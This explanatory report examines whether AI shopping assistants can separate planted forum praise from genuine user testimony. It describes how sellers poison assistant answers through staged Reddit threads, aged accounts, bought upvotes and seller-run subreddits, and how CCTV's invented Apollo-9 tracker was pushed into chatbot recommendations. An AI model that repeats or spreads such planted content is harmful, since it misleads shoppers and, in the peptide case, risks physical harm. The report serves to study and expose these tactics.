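# Can AI assistants tell astroturfing from independent user testimony when comparing products?

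## What does an AI assistant read when it is asked to compare products?

A search-augmented assistant is a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, that searches the web and writes its answer from the pages or excerpts it receives. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) says that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT to find and compare products. Much of the web's first-hand product advice is in forum threads and customer reviews, where sellers have a motive to plant praise for their own goods. Whether an assistant can tell planted praise from honest praise depends first on what it receives, and much of what a suspicious human reader would check never reaches it.

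### Planted praise and honest praise

Astroturfing is coordinated promotion made to look like the spontaneous opinion of ordinary people. For example, an air purifier company might have thirty accounts pose as happy owners and recommend its model in different threads over a month. A shill post is a post or comment that praises a product while hiding the author's stake in it. The US Federal Trade Commission (2025), which polices deceptive advertising, gives an example in its endorsement guides: an employee of a home-robot manufacturer promotes the firm's new product on a robotics discussion board, and the other members don't know where the poster works.

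The employee hides a material connection, meaning a payment, gift, job or other tie to a seller that readers would want to know about. The Commission's guides call for disclosure when the tie might affect how much weight people give the endorsement and the audience doesn't reasonably expect it. A film star in a television commercial doesn't have to disclose the fee, because viewers assume there is one. A woodworker who praises a lathe in online videos has to mention that the manufacturer sent it free if a significant minority of viewers likely don't know about the gift. This applies even if the manufacturer didn't ask for praise in return.

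Independent testimony is a report of experience from someone who has no stake in the product and whose report is not coordinated with others. An example is a buyer who paid full price and writes, after one winter, that the purifier's fan has started to rattle. Testimony can be independent even if the buyer is wrong. User-generated content (UGC) is text that any account holder can publish without an editor, such as a Reddit comment. The term describes where a text appears, not whether it is honest. The complaint about the fan and the robot employee's post are both UGC. Paid praise also appears outside UGC. The Commission's guides, for example, also cover a headphone review site that sells places in its rankings.

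### From question to recommendation

An assistant asked which of two air purifiers is better may not search the web at all. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, Claude searches for product information that might have changed and answers directly when stable knowledge is enough. A purifier comparison could fit either case. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) put 80 consumer questions from the Italian market to three engines with search switched on. OpenAI's gpt-5.5 searched in 98% of calls, Perplexity's Sonar in all of them, and Google's gemini-3.6-flash in only 44%.

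If the assistant does search, it rarely sends the question as typed. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers, reviews the results and may then send narrower queries. Google calls its version query fan-out. Given a question about a weedy lawn, its model generates parallel searches for herbicides, chemical-free weeding and prevention. For the purifiers, an assistant would probably send a query about test results, and perhaps others about noise and owners' complaints. Anthropic notes that comparative research can take ten searches or more.

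Each query returns a ranked list with little information about who wrote each result. Anthropic's guide gives four fields for a search result: the address, the title, the age of the page and the content. No field gives the author's name or employer, the age of the account or its other posts. The page's age is only the date of the site's last update, which doesn't show when any one comment in a long thread appeared.

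The assistant can then open the pages or rely on snippets, the short excerpts that a search engine returns. OpenAI's developer guide, *Web search*, lists searching, opening a page and finding text within a page as separate actions, and a model can stop after the first. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) measured how often models do this, using facts that had changed since the models' training. GPT-5.6 Luna, with its own web search, answered without opening a page 53.6% of the time. When asked whether Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal, the model ran one search, received 18 results, opened none and confirmed a claim that was five months out of date.

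When Walters and colleagues gave seven model configurations an identical frozen list of results, the share of snippet-only answers ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for qwen3-8b. Luna's share fell to 9.9%, so the search set-up seems to matter at least as much as the model. Snippet-only answers were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% for answers that cited a page the model had opened. None of the questions concerned products, and models may well read more or less when shopping. A snippet of a shill post might include "switched to this one and my allergies are gone" but leave out the username and a reply from someone asking why the account is two days old.

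An assistant that opens the thread gets the username and the sceptical reply, but not the posting history, which is on a separate profile page. Reading more pages won't reveal an interest that the poster never disclosed. The model may also not see everything in the thread. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude can write code that filters the results first and keeps only the relevant parts. This could remove the username, which is seldom relevant to which purifier is quieter.

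The assistant then selects which material to use. The most detailed evidence on this concerns Reddit Answers, an AI search feature that Reddit runs over its own threads. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) submitted 10,000 questions to it three times each and compared the comments it used with those it didn't. The system strongly favoured top-level comments that were already prominent in their threads. It was also more likely to select formal and directive language, and less likely to select language expressing personal experience. Rewriting the selected comments removed more of the personal voice, and use of the first person singular fell sharply. The questions came from communities about matters such as money, health, law and family, so the result may not carry over to shopping. If it does, answers will tend to lose sentences like "I ran it for a year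 and the fan rattles" and keep ones like "you should get the other one", which makes it harder to separate testimony from promotion.

The reader gets a recommendation written in a single voice, with a few links. In OpenAI's developer interface, each citation consists of an address, a title and a position in the text, so the reader has to click through to find out who praised a product. ChatGPT also displays summaries that the model writes from product reviews on public websites. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* states that the company does not verify those reviews or ratings.

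When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's shopping research feature in November 2025, it ran on a version of GPT-5 mini that the company had trained to read trusted sites and cite reliable ones. OpenAI says the feature also avoids spammy pages. Selecting whole sites helps against fake review sites, but it helps much less within a large forum like Reddit, where real owners and astroturfers post on the same domain.

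### What the model remembers

Some of an assistant's answer comes from the model's training rather than the search. OpenAI says that the products ChatGPT shows depend partly on responses the model generates before it considers any new search results. With this trained-in material, it is even harder than with a search snippet to tell who wrote the original text, where, when and with what interests. A model trained on thousands of forum comments about purifiers retains some information about which ones people liked, but no usable record of who those people were.

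Monaco and colleagues tried to separate the effects of memory and retrieval by collecting 19,200 answers to the same questions with search on and off. The most popular fifth of brands appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. This preference was present with search off and remained with search on. Memory can also influence what a model searches for. In some cases, gpt-5.5 named popular brands in its first query, which it writes before seeing any web page, although none of the underlying search terms named a brand.

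They also ran a controlled test in which gpt-5.5, gemini-3.6-flash, Sonar and deepseek-v3.2 ranked five product pages. Putting an invented brand name on a page lowered its rank, even though the product's attributes stayed the same. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), three models chose among ten skincare products that differed only in brand name, one real and nine invented. The models picked the real brand in all 670 valid trials.

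*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) found very limited evidence of popularity bias, and its six models often left out large, established brands entirely. This seems to conflict with the result from Monaco and colleagues, but they measured popularity by how often people search for a brand on Google. Google search interest was also the strongest predictor of which brands the six models recommended. Models seem to favour brands that people look up, which are not always the ones with the largest sales or advertising budgets.

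A model's memory of brands can limit the effect of planted praise, but it can also lead the model to discount correct evidence. Shill posts for an otherwise unknown brand have to overcome the model's preference for names it knows. That preference offers no such protection when the model compares two purifiers from familiar brands. Walters and colleagues found that models sometimes kept an outdated answer even with the correct page in the prompt. When they examined the internals of three open models, using football transfers as the test case, the page strengthened the new answer but didn't weaken the old one enough. A thread exposing a fake-review campaign might similarly fail to override a brand's old reputation.

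### Writing for the assistant

Sellers have noticed that AI assistants choose their sources. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means shaping web content so that assistants retrieve, cite or recommend it. Aggarwal and colleagues proposed it in *GEO* (2023) and found that adding citations, quotations and statistics to a page could raise its visibility in generated answers by up to 40%. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey, rejects that figure as a general claim because it was the best result on one metric in one configuration, and because general GEO recipes transfer poorly. Monaco and colleagues got negligible gains from rewriting pages without changing the facts.

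Many of these experiments also skip the search step, because the experimenters paste the rewritten page into the model's input beside a fixed set of rival pages. To include this step, researchers built the benchmark in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) from product pages for 80 fictional brands, which they published on the live web so that real assistants had to find them.

A company can practise GEO honestly, for example by adding test data to its own product page. GEO becomes astroturfing when it involves planting forum posts from fake owners for assistants to pick up. Google lists seeking inauthentic "mentions" among the tactics in use and tells site owners that it "isn't as helpful as it might seem". Google says this is because its ranking favours good content and its other systems block spam. It has an interest in making this claim and gives no figures to support it.

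### What shoppers see

How much forum discussion a shopper sees depends heavily on which assistant they use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026), an audit led from Maastricht University, took 117 real product questions from public logs of chatbot conversations. In September 2026, the team submitted each question from the Netherlands three times under each of five conditions: the ChatGPT and Gemini websites without logging in, the developer interface (API) of each, and AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear in many Google searches. The 1,755 attempts yielded 1,536 responses. The API runs used gpt-5.6-luna and gemini-3.5-flash-lite. Gemini's website also listed gemini-3.5-flash-lite as its default model, while ChatGPT's website did not disclose its default. OpenAI's developer guide already recommends a newer model, gpt-6-astra, so the results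 describe only September 2026.

| Measure | ChatGPT website | Gemini website | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers showing reddit.com, among those that display sources | not reported | 8.0% | 35.0% |
| Editorial and review sites, as a share of displayed domains | 56.7% | 45.2% | 25.4% |
| First-person preference, among answers that recommend a product | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Some product labelled "best", among the same answers | 73% | 43% | 48% |
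| Overlap in recommended products when the question is repeated | 17.8% | 28.7% | 42.1% |
| Overlap in displayed domains when the question is repeated | 26.0% | 29.8% | 45.9% |

A shill comment on Reddit is far more likely to appear as a source in a Google search than on the Gemini website. ChatGPT relied heavily on technology publishers, most often techradar.com and tomsguide.com. Both OpenAI and Google have agreements that give them real-time access to Reddit data, so the gap presumably has more to do with how sources are selected than with access. These results call for caution because the team could recover an AI Overview in only 134 of 351 searches, and a model sorted the domains into types with only a spot check by humans. A high share of editorial sites also doesn't prove that the sources are independent, as the paid headphone rankings show.

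The first-person figures are odd given the Reddit Answers result. Reddit Answers removed the first person when it rewrote people's testimony, but ChatGPT uses it in its own recommendations ("my pick would be"), even though it has owned neither purifier.

Overlap in the table is the number of items two answers share, divided by the number of different items across both. By that measure, ChatGPT's answers to a repeated question shared less than a fifth of their products, though the true figure is somewhat higher because "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" were counted as different products. ChatGPT's sources also changed between requests. It showed an average of 2.65 different domains per question after one request and 5.56 after three. A single screenshot of an assistant recommending or ignoring a shilled product is therefore weak evidence of how that assistant usually behaves.

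The displayed sources are also a poor record of what shaped the answer. OpenAI's API lists both the pages a search returned and those the answer cited. On average, a search returned 37.38 pages and the final answer cited 3.22 of them. OpenAI describes the longer list as the pages the model consulted, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues decline to infer from either list whether any page contributed to the recommendation. A planted thread could change the recommendation without appearing among the links, and one that does appear may have had no effect. The Reddit percentages therefore measure exposure rather than influence.

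The API also does not reproduce the consumer product. When sent identical questions moments apart, the ChatGPT website and its API shared on average 12.0% of their domains, and Gemini's website and API shared 14.8%. Reddit was 29.1 percentage points more likely to appear in Gemini's API than on its website, so an experimenter using that API would see much more forum content than an ordinary user does. The team notes that most research on assistants as shopping advisers has used APIs and researcher-written questions. The team's own audit excluded questions that name specific products, so its 117 questions include none like "Which of these two air purifiers is better?"

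### Labelling, discounting and recommending

Telling astroturfing from independent testimony takes several abilities, and a model may have some without the others. One is labelling, the task of classifying a given post by whether someone paid for it. A request to label a post itself raises the possibility that it was paid for, which a shopper's question about purifiers does not.

A model discounts a post if the post influences it less than the same words from an independent owner would. It might label a post as paid when asked and still rely on it when writing a recommendation, much as people recognize an advertisement and still buy the product. It might also discount a post without labelling it as paid, by giving little weight to any stranger's enthusiasm.

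Shoppers care whether the final recommendation stays sound, and neither of the other abilities guarantees that. An assistant could discount each of five planted comments and still be swayed by their number. It could also miss all five and still give good advice, because it read a laboratory test that settled the question or because the shilled purifier happens to be the better machine. An assistant that ignored all enthusiasm on forums would never fall for a shill post, but it would also disregard every owner who simply likes the product.

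## How are paid endorsements planted in online communities?

Sellers plant praise in forums in a few recurring ways. Each uses something readers take as a sign of an ordinary person, such as a plausible question, an account with a history, or a good score from other users. Outsiders know about these methods mostly from moderators who find the posts and marketers who sell them, and the marketers have an incentive to exaggerate how well their methods work.

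### What makes a planted post look ordinary

Moderators seem to worry most about staged questions, where someone posts a broad question and a seller's people mention brand names in the replies. PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) quotes a moderator of r/Biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, who gave the example of a thread asking whether vitamin D deserves the hype. The question names no product, and nearly every member has a view on it, so the planted mentions sit among many sincere replies. In a cruder version, one person uses two accounts, one to ask and one to answer.

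The moderator believes that agencies study which threads AI systems favour and then write similar ones. This is a sensible plan, since Goyal and colleagues found that Reddit Answers favours comments that are already prominent, but the moderator offered no measurements of whether it works.

A new account that praises one particular air purifier fools few people. Campaigns therefore buy old accounts or "warm up" new ones by posting about unrelated subjects for a while before promoting anything. A sceptical reader who checks the profile then sees posts about other subjects, such as football and baking, as they would on an ordinary user's profile.

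Some campaigns pay real people to post instead of using fake accounts. TechSpot reports that this happens on r/Biohackers, sometimes with rewards other than money. These people have genuine posting histories and may even like the product. The only thing wrong with their posts is the missing disclosure, so a test for bots won't catch them.

Marketers can also buy votes. Readers take a comment's score as other users' judgment of it, and a high score moves the comment up the page, where people and assistants are more likely to read it. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google*, an earlier report on marketers who wanted to rank in Google's results, quotes one who calls upvotes "quite easy to manipulate". It also describes software that looks for relevant threads and posts replies mentioning a client's product.

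A seller can also run the whole community. According to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), the founder of a marketing agency told Bloomberg that some customers in niche industries had got AI citations by creating subreddits on their topic, which made them the moderators. Visitors can't tell from a topic name that a seller owns the forum, and the seller can decide which complaints stay up. Nothing is wrong with a forum that openly belongs to a brand, and Csutoras (2026), in *At Mod World, Reddit’s CEO Just Gave Brands More Reasons To Build*, argues that Reddit's current direction gives companies a stronger reason to start one.

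Sellers advertise these services in public, so their existence is well documented, but their results are less so. The automated service that 404 Media described promised that many of its replies would get "lots of upvotes", yet Reddit had banned most of the accounts its founder showed off as examples. The agency founder who spoke to Bloomberg said that ChatGPT had cited some of her agency's posts within a day, and that Reddit had since taken some of them down. Her statement about the removals is more credible than the one about the citations, because it doesn't help her business.

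### The peptide threads on r/Biohackers

In late May 2026 the moderators of r/Biohackers announced that they would no longer accept new standalone posts about peptides or hormone replacement therapy. They moved both subjects to weekly megathreads, which collect all discussion of a topic in one place. The moderators wrote that "companies are using us for AEO" (answer engine optimisation, much the same as GEO). They also blamed a surge in AI use in the forum and in interest in peptides. 404 Media first reported the story on 3 June in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*.

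Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and the ones that interest biohackers are mostly injectable. Some, such as insulin and the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and weight loss, have regulatory approval and extensive research behind them. Researchers have tested others only in animals. The moderators said that teenagers were posting about peptides, hoping to grow a few inches, and that vendors were trying to sell to young people. A shill post for a purifier costs a reader some money, but with peptides the moderators were concerned about "actual physical harm".

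One of the moderators was fairly relaxed about brand accounts and paid individuals recommending things in threads, because such marketing "has always existed", but was alarmed by threads designed from the start to feed an AI system. The Federal Trade Commission's disclosure guides are stricter about paid recommendations than this moderator was.

One moderator said that spotting planted posts had mostly become "pattern recognition", and that "you literally just sort of know what to look for". The moderators read the forum every day, so their judgment deserves some weight. But they gave no count of planted posts or list of accounts that others could check, and their judgment doesn't establish that any chatbot changed its advice. The same moderator worried about punishing innocent members, and the new rule does restrict them, since even a member who has a bad reaction to a peptide has to report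 it in the megathread.

The megathreads presumably help by giving moderators one place to watch and by removing the catchy titles that search engines match to shoppers' questions. They don't affect older threads, which assistants can still find. Reddit told 404 Media that its safety teams combine human review with automated tools, and that it gives moderators tools to detect and suspend likely spammers.

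### The fitness tracker that didn't exist

r/Biohackers shows planting as its targets see it. China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster, showed the process from the other end. Its annual consumer rights programme on 15 March 2026 featured the Apollo-9, a fitness tracker that CCTV had invented for the purpose. China Media Project (2026) explains that an industry insider, working at the broadcaster's request, used commercially available software to write reviews by fictional consumers and endorsements from non-existent experts, and then to spread them online. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) puts the output at just over ten fake articles.

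Jungco (2026), in *China Probe*, relays the South China Morning Post's report that CCTV then asked two chatbots to recommend smart health bracelets, and both ranked the Apollo-9 near the top. A hidden camera caught the software's operator saying that people in the GEO industry "are basically poisoning" AI. According to China Media Project, a popular chatbot was recommending the tracker soon after the material went out, and several platforms were doing so three days later.

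The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that a chatbot described the wristband as having "quantum-entanglement sensors" and "black hole-level battery life". No wristband has such sensors, so the description alone should have cast doubt on the reviews, whoever wrote them.

In tests by Monaco and colleagues that changed only the brand name, an invented name lowered a product's rank. The Apollo-9 also came with extravagant specifications and a set of articles that agreed with one another, which could have outweighed the disadvantage of an unknown name.

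The broadcast is a weak measurement. CCTV didn't name the chatbots, so nobody can assign the failure to a particular model or check whether a newer version still has it. ByteDance said its Doubao chatbot was unaffected, and Alibaba said the same about its Qwen model's reasoning. Both could be right if CCTV tested other products. The reports also don't give the number of times the reporters asked, which matters because Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that answers to a repeated shopping question can vary considerably.

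Some users were still getting recommendations for the Apollo-9 a day after the broadcast, though most chatbots later described it as not real. Unusual publicity helped the chatbots, because a national television programme had just exposed the product and newspapers had repeated the story. A mediocre purifier with a dozen planted reviews would not get that coverage.

Besides the case CCTV staged, Chinese media have reported on a paying customer, a boiler manufacturer in Qingdao. It bought a six-month package from a GEO firm, which used AI to write articles around chosen keywords and posted them through thousands of accounts. The Star reports that during that time, the manufacturer appeared at the top when users asked various assistants for boiler brands. The report includes no comparison from before the campaign, so it is unclear whether the manufacturer would have appeared there anyway.

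### Do weak products gain the most?

The Apollo-9 had no real owners, so all its praise had to be fake. A common economic argument is that bad products in general gain the most from fake praise because they earn little honest praise. CUHK Business School's *Can you truly trust AI recommendations?* describes a game-theoretic model of this incentive by Liao Chenxi of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Tony Ke and Xu Xiaoyan.

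In the model, a firm sells a product of either high or low quality. A high-quality product attracts many genuine reviews, while a low-quality product attracts few, so its firm has to produce synthetic ones. The AI system treats genuine and synthetic content alike, and recommends a product once it has enough favourable evidence. Shoppers can't observe quality directly. They discover the product through the AI system, check it against other sources and then decide whether to buy. If they find out that the praise was synthetic, they think less of the product, whatever its true quality.

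The claim that weak products gain most from planted praise depends heavily on how well shoppers check recommendations. Suppose, for illustration, that planted praise raises a good purifier's chance of being recommended by an assistant from 60% to 70%, and a bad purifier's from 5% to 50%. If shoppers buy whatever the assistant recommends, the bad seller gains 45 sales per hundred shoppers and the good seller only 10. Now suppose shoppers check first, and 40% of those recommended the good purifier buy it, but only 5% of those recommended the bad one do. The good seller then gains 4 sales per hundred shoppers and the bad seller about 2.

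Liao's conclusions depend on how bad the low-quality products are. If they are terrible, allowing synthetic content harms shoppers, and a good firm caught using it risks being mistaken for a seller of terrible products. If they are mediocre, synthetic content can widen the market and help a good product that hasn't attracted much discussion. Liao therefore warns that banning synthetic content entirely may backfire.

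The assumption that quality produces praise is reasonable for a purifier that has been on sale for five years. But a good purifier from a new company has few owners, so it gets about as little genuine praise as a bad one. If models also favour well-known brands, an otherwise honest new company may be as tempted to plant reviews as a dishonest one.

Some evidence links fake praise to poor quality. Lester (2019), in *Amazon tech with fake reviews rated 'Don't Buy' in Which? labs*, reported that the British consumer organisation Which? tested highly rated technology products sold on Amazon, including some with the "Amazon's Choice" label, and rated them "Don't Buy". This shows that fake reviews and poor quality can occur together, but it doesn't show that sellers of good products are any less likely to use fake reviews.

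Checking is the assumption I would trust least for forum advice — and the numbers above show how much rests on it.

A peptide buyer can't test purity at home, let alone long-term safety. Other sources a careful shopper consults may contain the same planted praise. The penalty for getting caught may also be smaller than in the model, because shoppers can rarely trace an anonymous comment to the firm behind it, and a vendor that can start again under a new name has little reputation to lose.

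CUHK Business School also separates synthetic content from fake reviews, on the grounds that synthetic content targets AI systems rather than consumers. One of its own examples, a company that posts a question on Reddit and answers it from a second account, undermines this distinction because it is a shill post that people reading the thread will also see.

### What Reddit does about it

On 25 March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced new rules for automated accounts. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) lists labels for permitted automation, continued removal of spam, and checks on selected accounts to confirm that the holder is human. The labels read "[App]" and began appearing on account profiles on 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Brands have been able to get verified profiles since late 2025,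 which helps companies that want to post openly.

Huffman said that the human check would apply in "rare" cases, when an account shows signs of automation. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. The methods include Face ID and passkeys, which work on the user's own device. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) quotes Huffman as saying that the aim is to confirm there is "a person behind the account, not who that ...".

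That protects anonymity, which is part of why people speak frankly on Reddit. It also means the check does little against several of the forms above, since a paid enthusiast is a person and passes, as does the employee of the robot manufacturer in the Federal Trade Commission's example. The check makes large automated campaigns harder to run, and may push sellers towards paying real people.

In June, Huffman said Reddit's systems block up to 23 million views of spam a day and revoke nearly 2 million inauthentic votes, according to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21*. On 6 July, the company added that improved automated systems had caught about 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day in the first quarter of 2026. It said it uses language models to find coordinated behaviour and "artificial hype" that its older systems missed.

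Reddit said that users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20%, but news outlets differ on the comparison period. The Star and Social Media Today give it as a year earlier, while Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026) gives it as the previous three months. Social Media Today also took the 23 million views as a sign of a significant increase in inauthentic activity. Reddit says it caught more because its tools improved, not because spam grew much. Both explanations fit the numbers, since removals rise when spam grows and when detection improves.

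All these figures come from a company that licenses its users' conversations to OpenAI and Google and benefits if those conversations look authentic. The figures cover all spam, and the share that is disguised product praise is unknown. In the earlier transparency report that 404 Media cited, spam made up two-thirds of takedowns and "content manipulation" 2.7%, but a shill post could be counted in either category.

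Volunteer community moderators made more than 52% of post and comment removals in the second half of 2025, The Star reports. The removal of planted posts about a niche product therefore depends largely on whether a few volunteers recognise them.

### What the law requires

Consumer law limits which endorsements a seller may commission, separately from any platform rules about which posts stay up. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials, in effect since October 2024, forbids businesses to create, buy or sell reviews by people who don't exist or who never used the product, including reviews written by AI. It also forbids paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, and presenting a review site the company controls as independent. Managers who review their own firm's products have to disclose the connection.

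The Federal Trade Commission's rule on reviews and testimonials covers fake followers and similar signs of social media influence when a buyer uses them to misrepresent its importance for commercial purposes. It is less clear whether the rule covers votes bought for a single forum comment. The rule's ban on fake reviews may not apply to a real customer who is paid for an honest post, if the payment doesn't depend on what the post says. The payment must still be disclosed, because that duty comes from the older law on deceptive advertising that the Commission's endorsement guides interpret.

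Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews and reviews that conceal an incentive since April 2025. It also requires anyone who publishes reviews to take reasonable steps against them, and the Competition and Markets Authority can fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. A European Union directive has forbidden traders to submit or commission false consumer reviews and endorsements since May 2022. An older provision in the directive forbids traders to pose as consumers, as they do in staged forum replies.

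Enforcement has included warnings and negotiated commitments. In December 2025 the Federal Trade Commission sent letters to ten companies about possible violations of its rule. The British authority obtained commitments on fake reviews from Google in January 2025 and from Amazon that June, after investigations that began under earlier law. Those commitments cover reviews on the two companies' own services, so they do not apply to a Reddit thread about peptides.

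China had no regulation specific to GEO when CCTV's programme aired. Xie Yongjiang, a law professor at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, argued that the country's advertising law may already apply, because it requires advertisements to be identifiable and GEO content carries no label. Jungco reports that more than ten firms signed an industry pledge not to manipulate algorithmic results.

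These laws require the seller or the poster to disclose a connection, but they are hard to enforce because proving a breach means finding a payment that both parties are hiding. Even an honest disclosure may be left out of the snippet or the assistant's summary. *Position*, a paper on the governance of GEO, therefore treats undisclosed commercial influence in an AI answer's evidence and reasoning as a separate risk.

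### Why nobody knows how common it is

To estimate how much forum praise is paid for, a researcher would need a sample of posts and know whether each one was paid for. Successful astroturfers don't reveal this, and removed posts are a poor substitute because they leave out the paid posts that nobody detected.

In a rare case that became public in 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-generated comments on r/changemyview, a debating forum. They said that they had started with 34 accounts and that Reddit had hidden the posts of 21 within two weeks. The other 13, roughly four in ten, kept posting. Moderators counted about 1,700 comments in all. However, the accounts weren't selling anything, and the experiment came before Reddit's 2026 tools.

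People disagree about whether a post is an advertisement even when they can see all of it. *CHASM* (2026), a study of covert advertising on Chinese social media, counts a post as a covert advertisement only if its author clearly intends to promote something for direct financial gain from the brand. It acknowledges that readers differ on where ordinary praise becomes promotional exaggeration.

Counting posts doesn't avoid the problem. In *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, Vijeh examined 51,129 comments from six subreddits about knives. He runs a website for knife collectors, so he has a stake in those forums being worth reading. He identified the 5% of regular commenters who named brands most persistently (49 accounts) and counted how many of the brand mentions in "what should I buy" threads came from them. To estimate how many would come from them by chance, he shuffled the commenters'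 names across the mentions a thousand times.

The 49 accounts wrote 11.3% of the 1,471 mentions, against 7.9% expected by chance, an excess of about 50 mentions. For one brand the gap was far wider, at 31% against 8%. This does not establish that the accounts were paid, because a devoted fan or an employee posting in the evening would also name the same brand in every thread. The accounts were on average about four and a half years old and active in 66 subreddits, much like a comparison group. That profile fits both innocent enthusiasts and the carefully aged accounts that sellers promise to deliver.

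Estimates of the industry's size also don't show how many of the supposed owners praising an air purifier have used one. For 2025, research cited by the South China Morning Post put China's GEO market at about 250 million yuan ($36 million), while the market research firm iiMedia put it at almost 35 billion yuan ($5.1 billion). The second figure is 140 times the first, so the two must measure very different things. Both would include companies that pay someone to improve their own product pages.

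## When do moderators and sincere users mislead?

Praise can mislead shoppers even when no one fakes an account or pays for a post. A forum's moderator may have a business interest in the products members discuss, and honest owners may describe a product in ways that give other shoppers the wrong impression. Better spam detection helps little with either problem.

### What a moderator's endorsement is worth

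Reddit's volunteer moderators either create a subreddit or are appointed by its existing moderators, and some communities hold elections. None of these routes tests whether someone knows about air purifiers or has an interest in selling them. A moderator's endorsement deserves a little extra weight if they have read purifier threads for years, because they have seen many complaints, including some that other members never saw.

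A moderator's powers matter more than their endorsement. Moderators can pin posts and comments, remove other people's, and ban members. Suppose forty owners review a purifier and half recommend it. Adding one shill post raises the share of recommendations to 21 out of 41, or 51%. If a moderator instead removes ten complaints, the share rises to 20 out of 30, or 67%. A seller without moderator powers would have to plant twenty fake recommendations to reach the same share.

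After those removals, every post left in the thread is independent testimony, so even a perfect detector of paid posts would flag nothing. An assistant that opened the thread couldn't read the ten removed complaints. Pinning may also help a favoured comment get into Reddit Answers, which is more likely to use prominent comments, though Goyal and colleagues didn't test pinned ones.

Many moderators use these powers against hidden promotion, as those of r/Biohackers did. EMARKETER's *Are marketers seeking AI citations ruining Reddit?*, citing Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a business software subreddit that banned promotional posts in June 2026 after a flood of marketing campaigns. The moderators of r/jewelry warned members to watch for disguised marketing when a jewellery retailer advertised for a "Reddit strategy manager". Members seem to appreciate such rules. *Reddit Rules and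 Rulers* (2025), which tracked the rules of thousands of communities over more than five years, found that rules about commercial activity were among those most strongly associated with a good opinion of how a community is run. This is only a correlation, and members can think well of their moderators without knowing who they work for.

### Moderators with a commercial interest

A well-documented case from 2013 concerns joke pictures, not products. Quickmeme, a website for captioning images, got much of its traffic from Reddit. Alfonso recounts in *The Reddit sleuths who brought down a meme empire* that r/AdviceAnimals, the main forum for such images, elected a quiet new moderator in 2011. When a rival site, Livememe, appeared the next year, he deleted links to it as soon as they began to collect upvotes. He told his colleagues that the links sent people to advertisements. One of them eventually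 checked his record and found that he had never removed a Quickmeme post.

That colleague expelled him in March 2013, nearly a year after starting to investigate, but a more senior moderator reinstated him two days later for lack of evidence. Another moderator then noticed that on weekday mornings nearly every Quickmeme post got at least six upvotes almost instantly, while posts from competing sites got about as many downvotes. Finally, the suspect entered the moderators' chatroom under a name that matched one of Quickmeme's owners. Reddit banned both the account and the site.

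The owner denied any malicious voting and said that others had manipulated votes to push Quickmeme out. According to Quartz's *How to get to the top of Reddit*, the company also claimed to have planted a moderator only to counter unfair voting by its competitors. Even if that is true, a business was secretly moderating a forum that determined how much traffic it got. The moderator's colleagues could examine his removals and still took more than a year to prove the connection, and a shopper or an assistant reading a thread has much less evidence than they did.

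A dispute over r/codingbootcamp is more recent and less settled. Codesmith is a coding bootcamp, a short, expensive course that prepares people for programming jobs. In *The Story of Codesmith* (2025), Lofgren alleges that the subreddit's most active moderator, who had co-founded a competing company, used the forum to wear down Codesmith's reputation. Lofgren's team read the moderator's posts and comments by hand and counted 425 negative ones about Codesmith over 487 days. Lofgren also alleges that posts defending the school disappeared. When he asked ChatGPT whether Codesmith was a good bootcamp, the answer drew on the same hostile threads he had found through Google.

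The moderator denies having a financial motive. In replies preserved in an anonymous archive of his posts, he says his company was never a bootcamp. It prepares working engineers for job interviews, and by his account 99% of its customers now have at least two years' experience, although years ago about a third were bootcamp graduates with none. He says he takes no salary from it, and that he recommended Codesmith for two years but stopped because of staff losses, cutbacks and worsening results for graduates. In some threads he disclosed his company and his possible bias before giving advice. He later described himself as a former moderator.

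Lofgren's count of 425 posts shows persistence, but any member could have written them. Only the charge about removals depends on moderator powers, and he gives no count of removals. Codesmith's current and former chief executives told him that revenue had fallen by about 80% from a peak of $23.5 million, and that Reddit caused about half of the fall. They have a reason to blame Reddit, and hiring of new programmers slumped in the same period.

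The two sides cite different job placement rates for the school. Lofgren reports that 70% of full-time graduates in 2023–2024 found jobs in the field within a year, while the moderator gives a figure of 42% within six months for 2023. Both figures come from reports to the same industry body, and both could be right, because people keep finding jobs after the sixth month. An assistant that read only the subreddit would probably repeat the lower figure.

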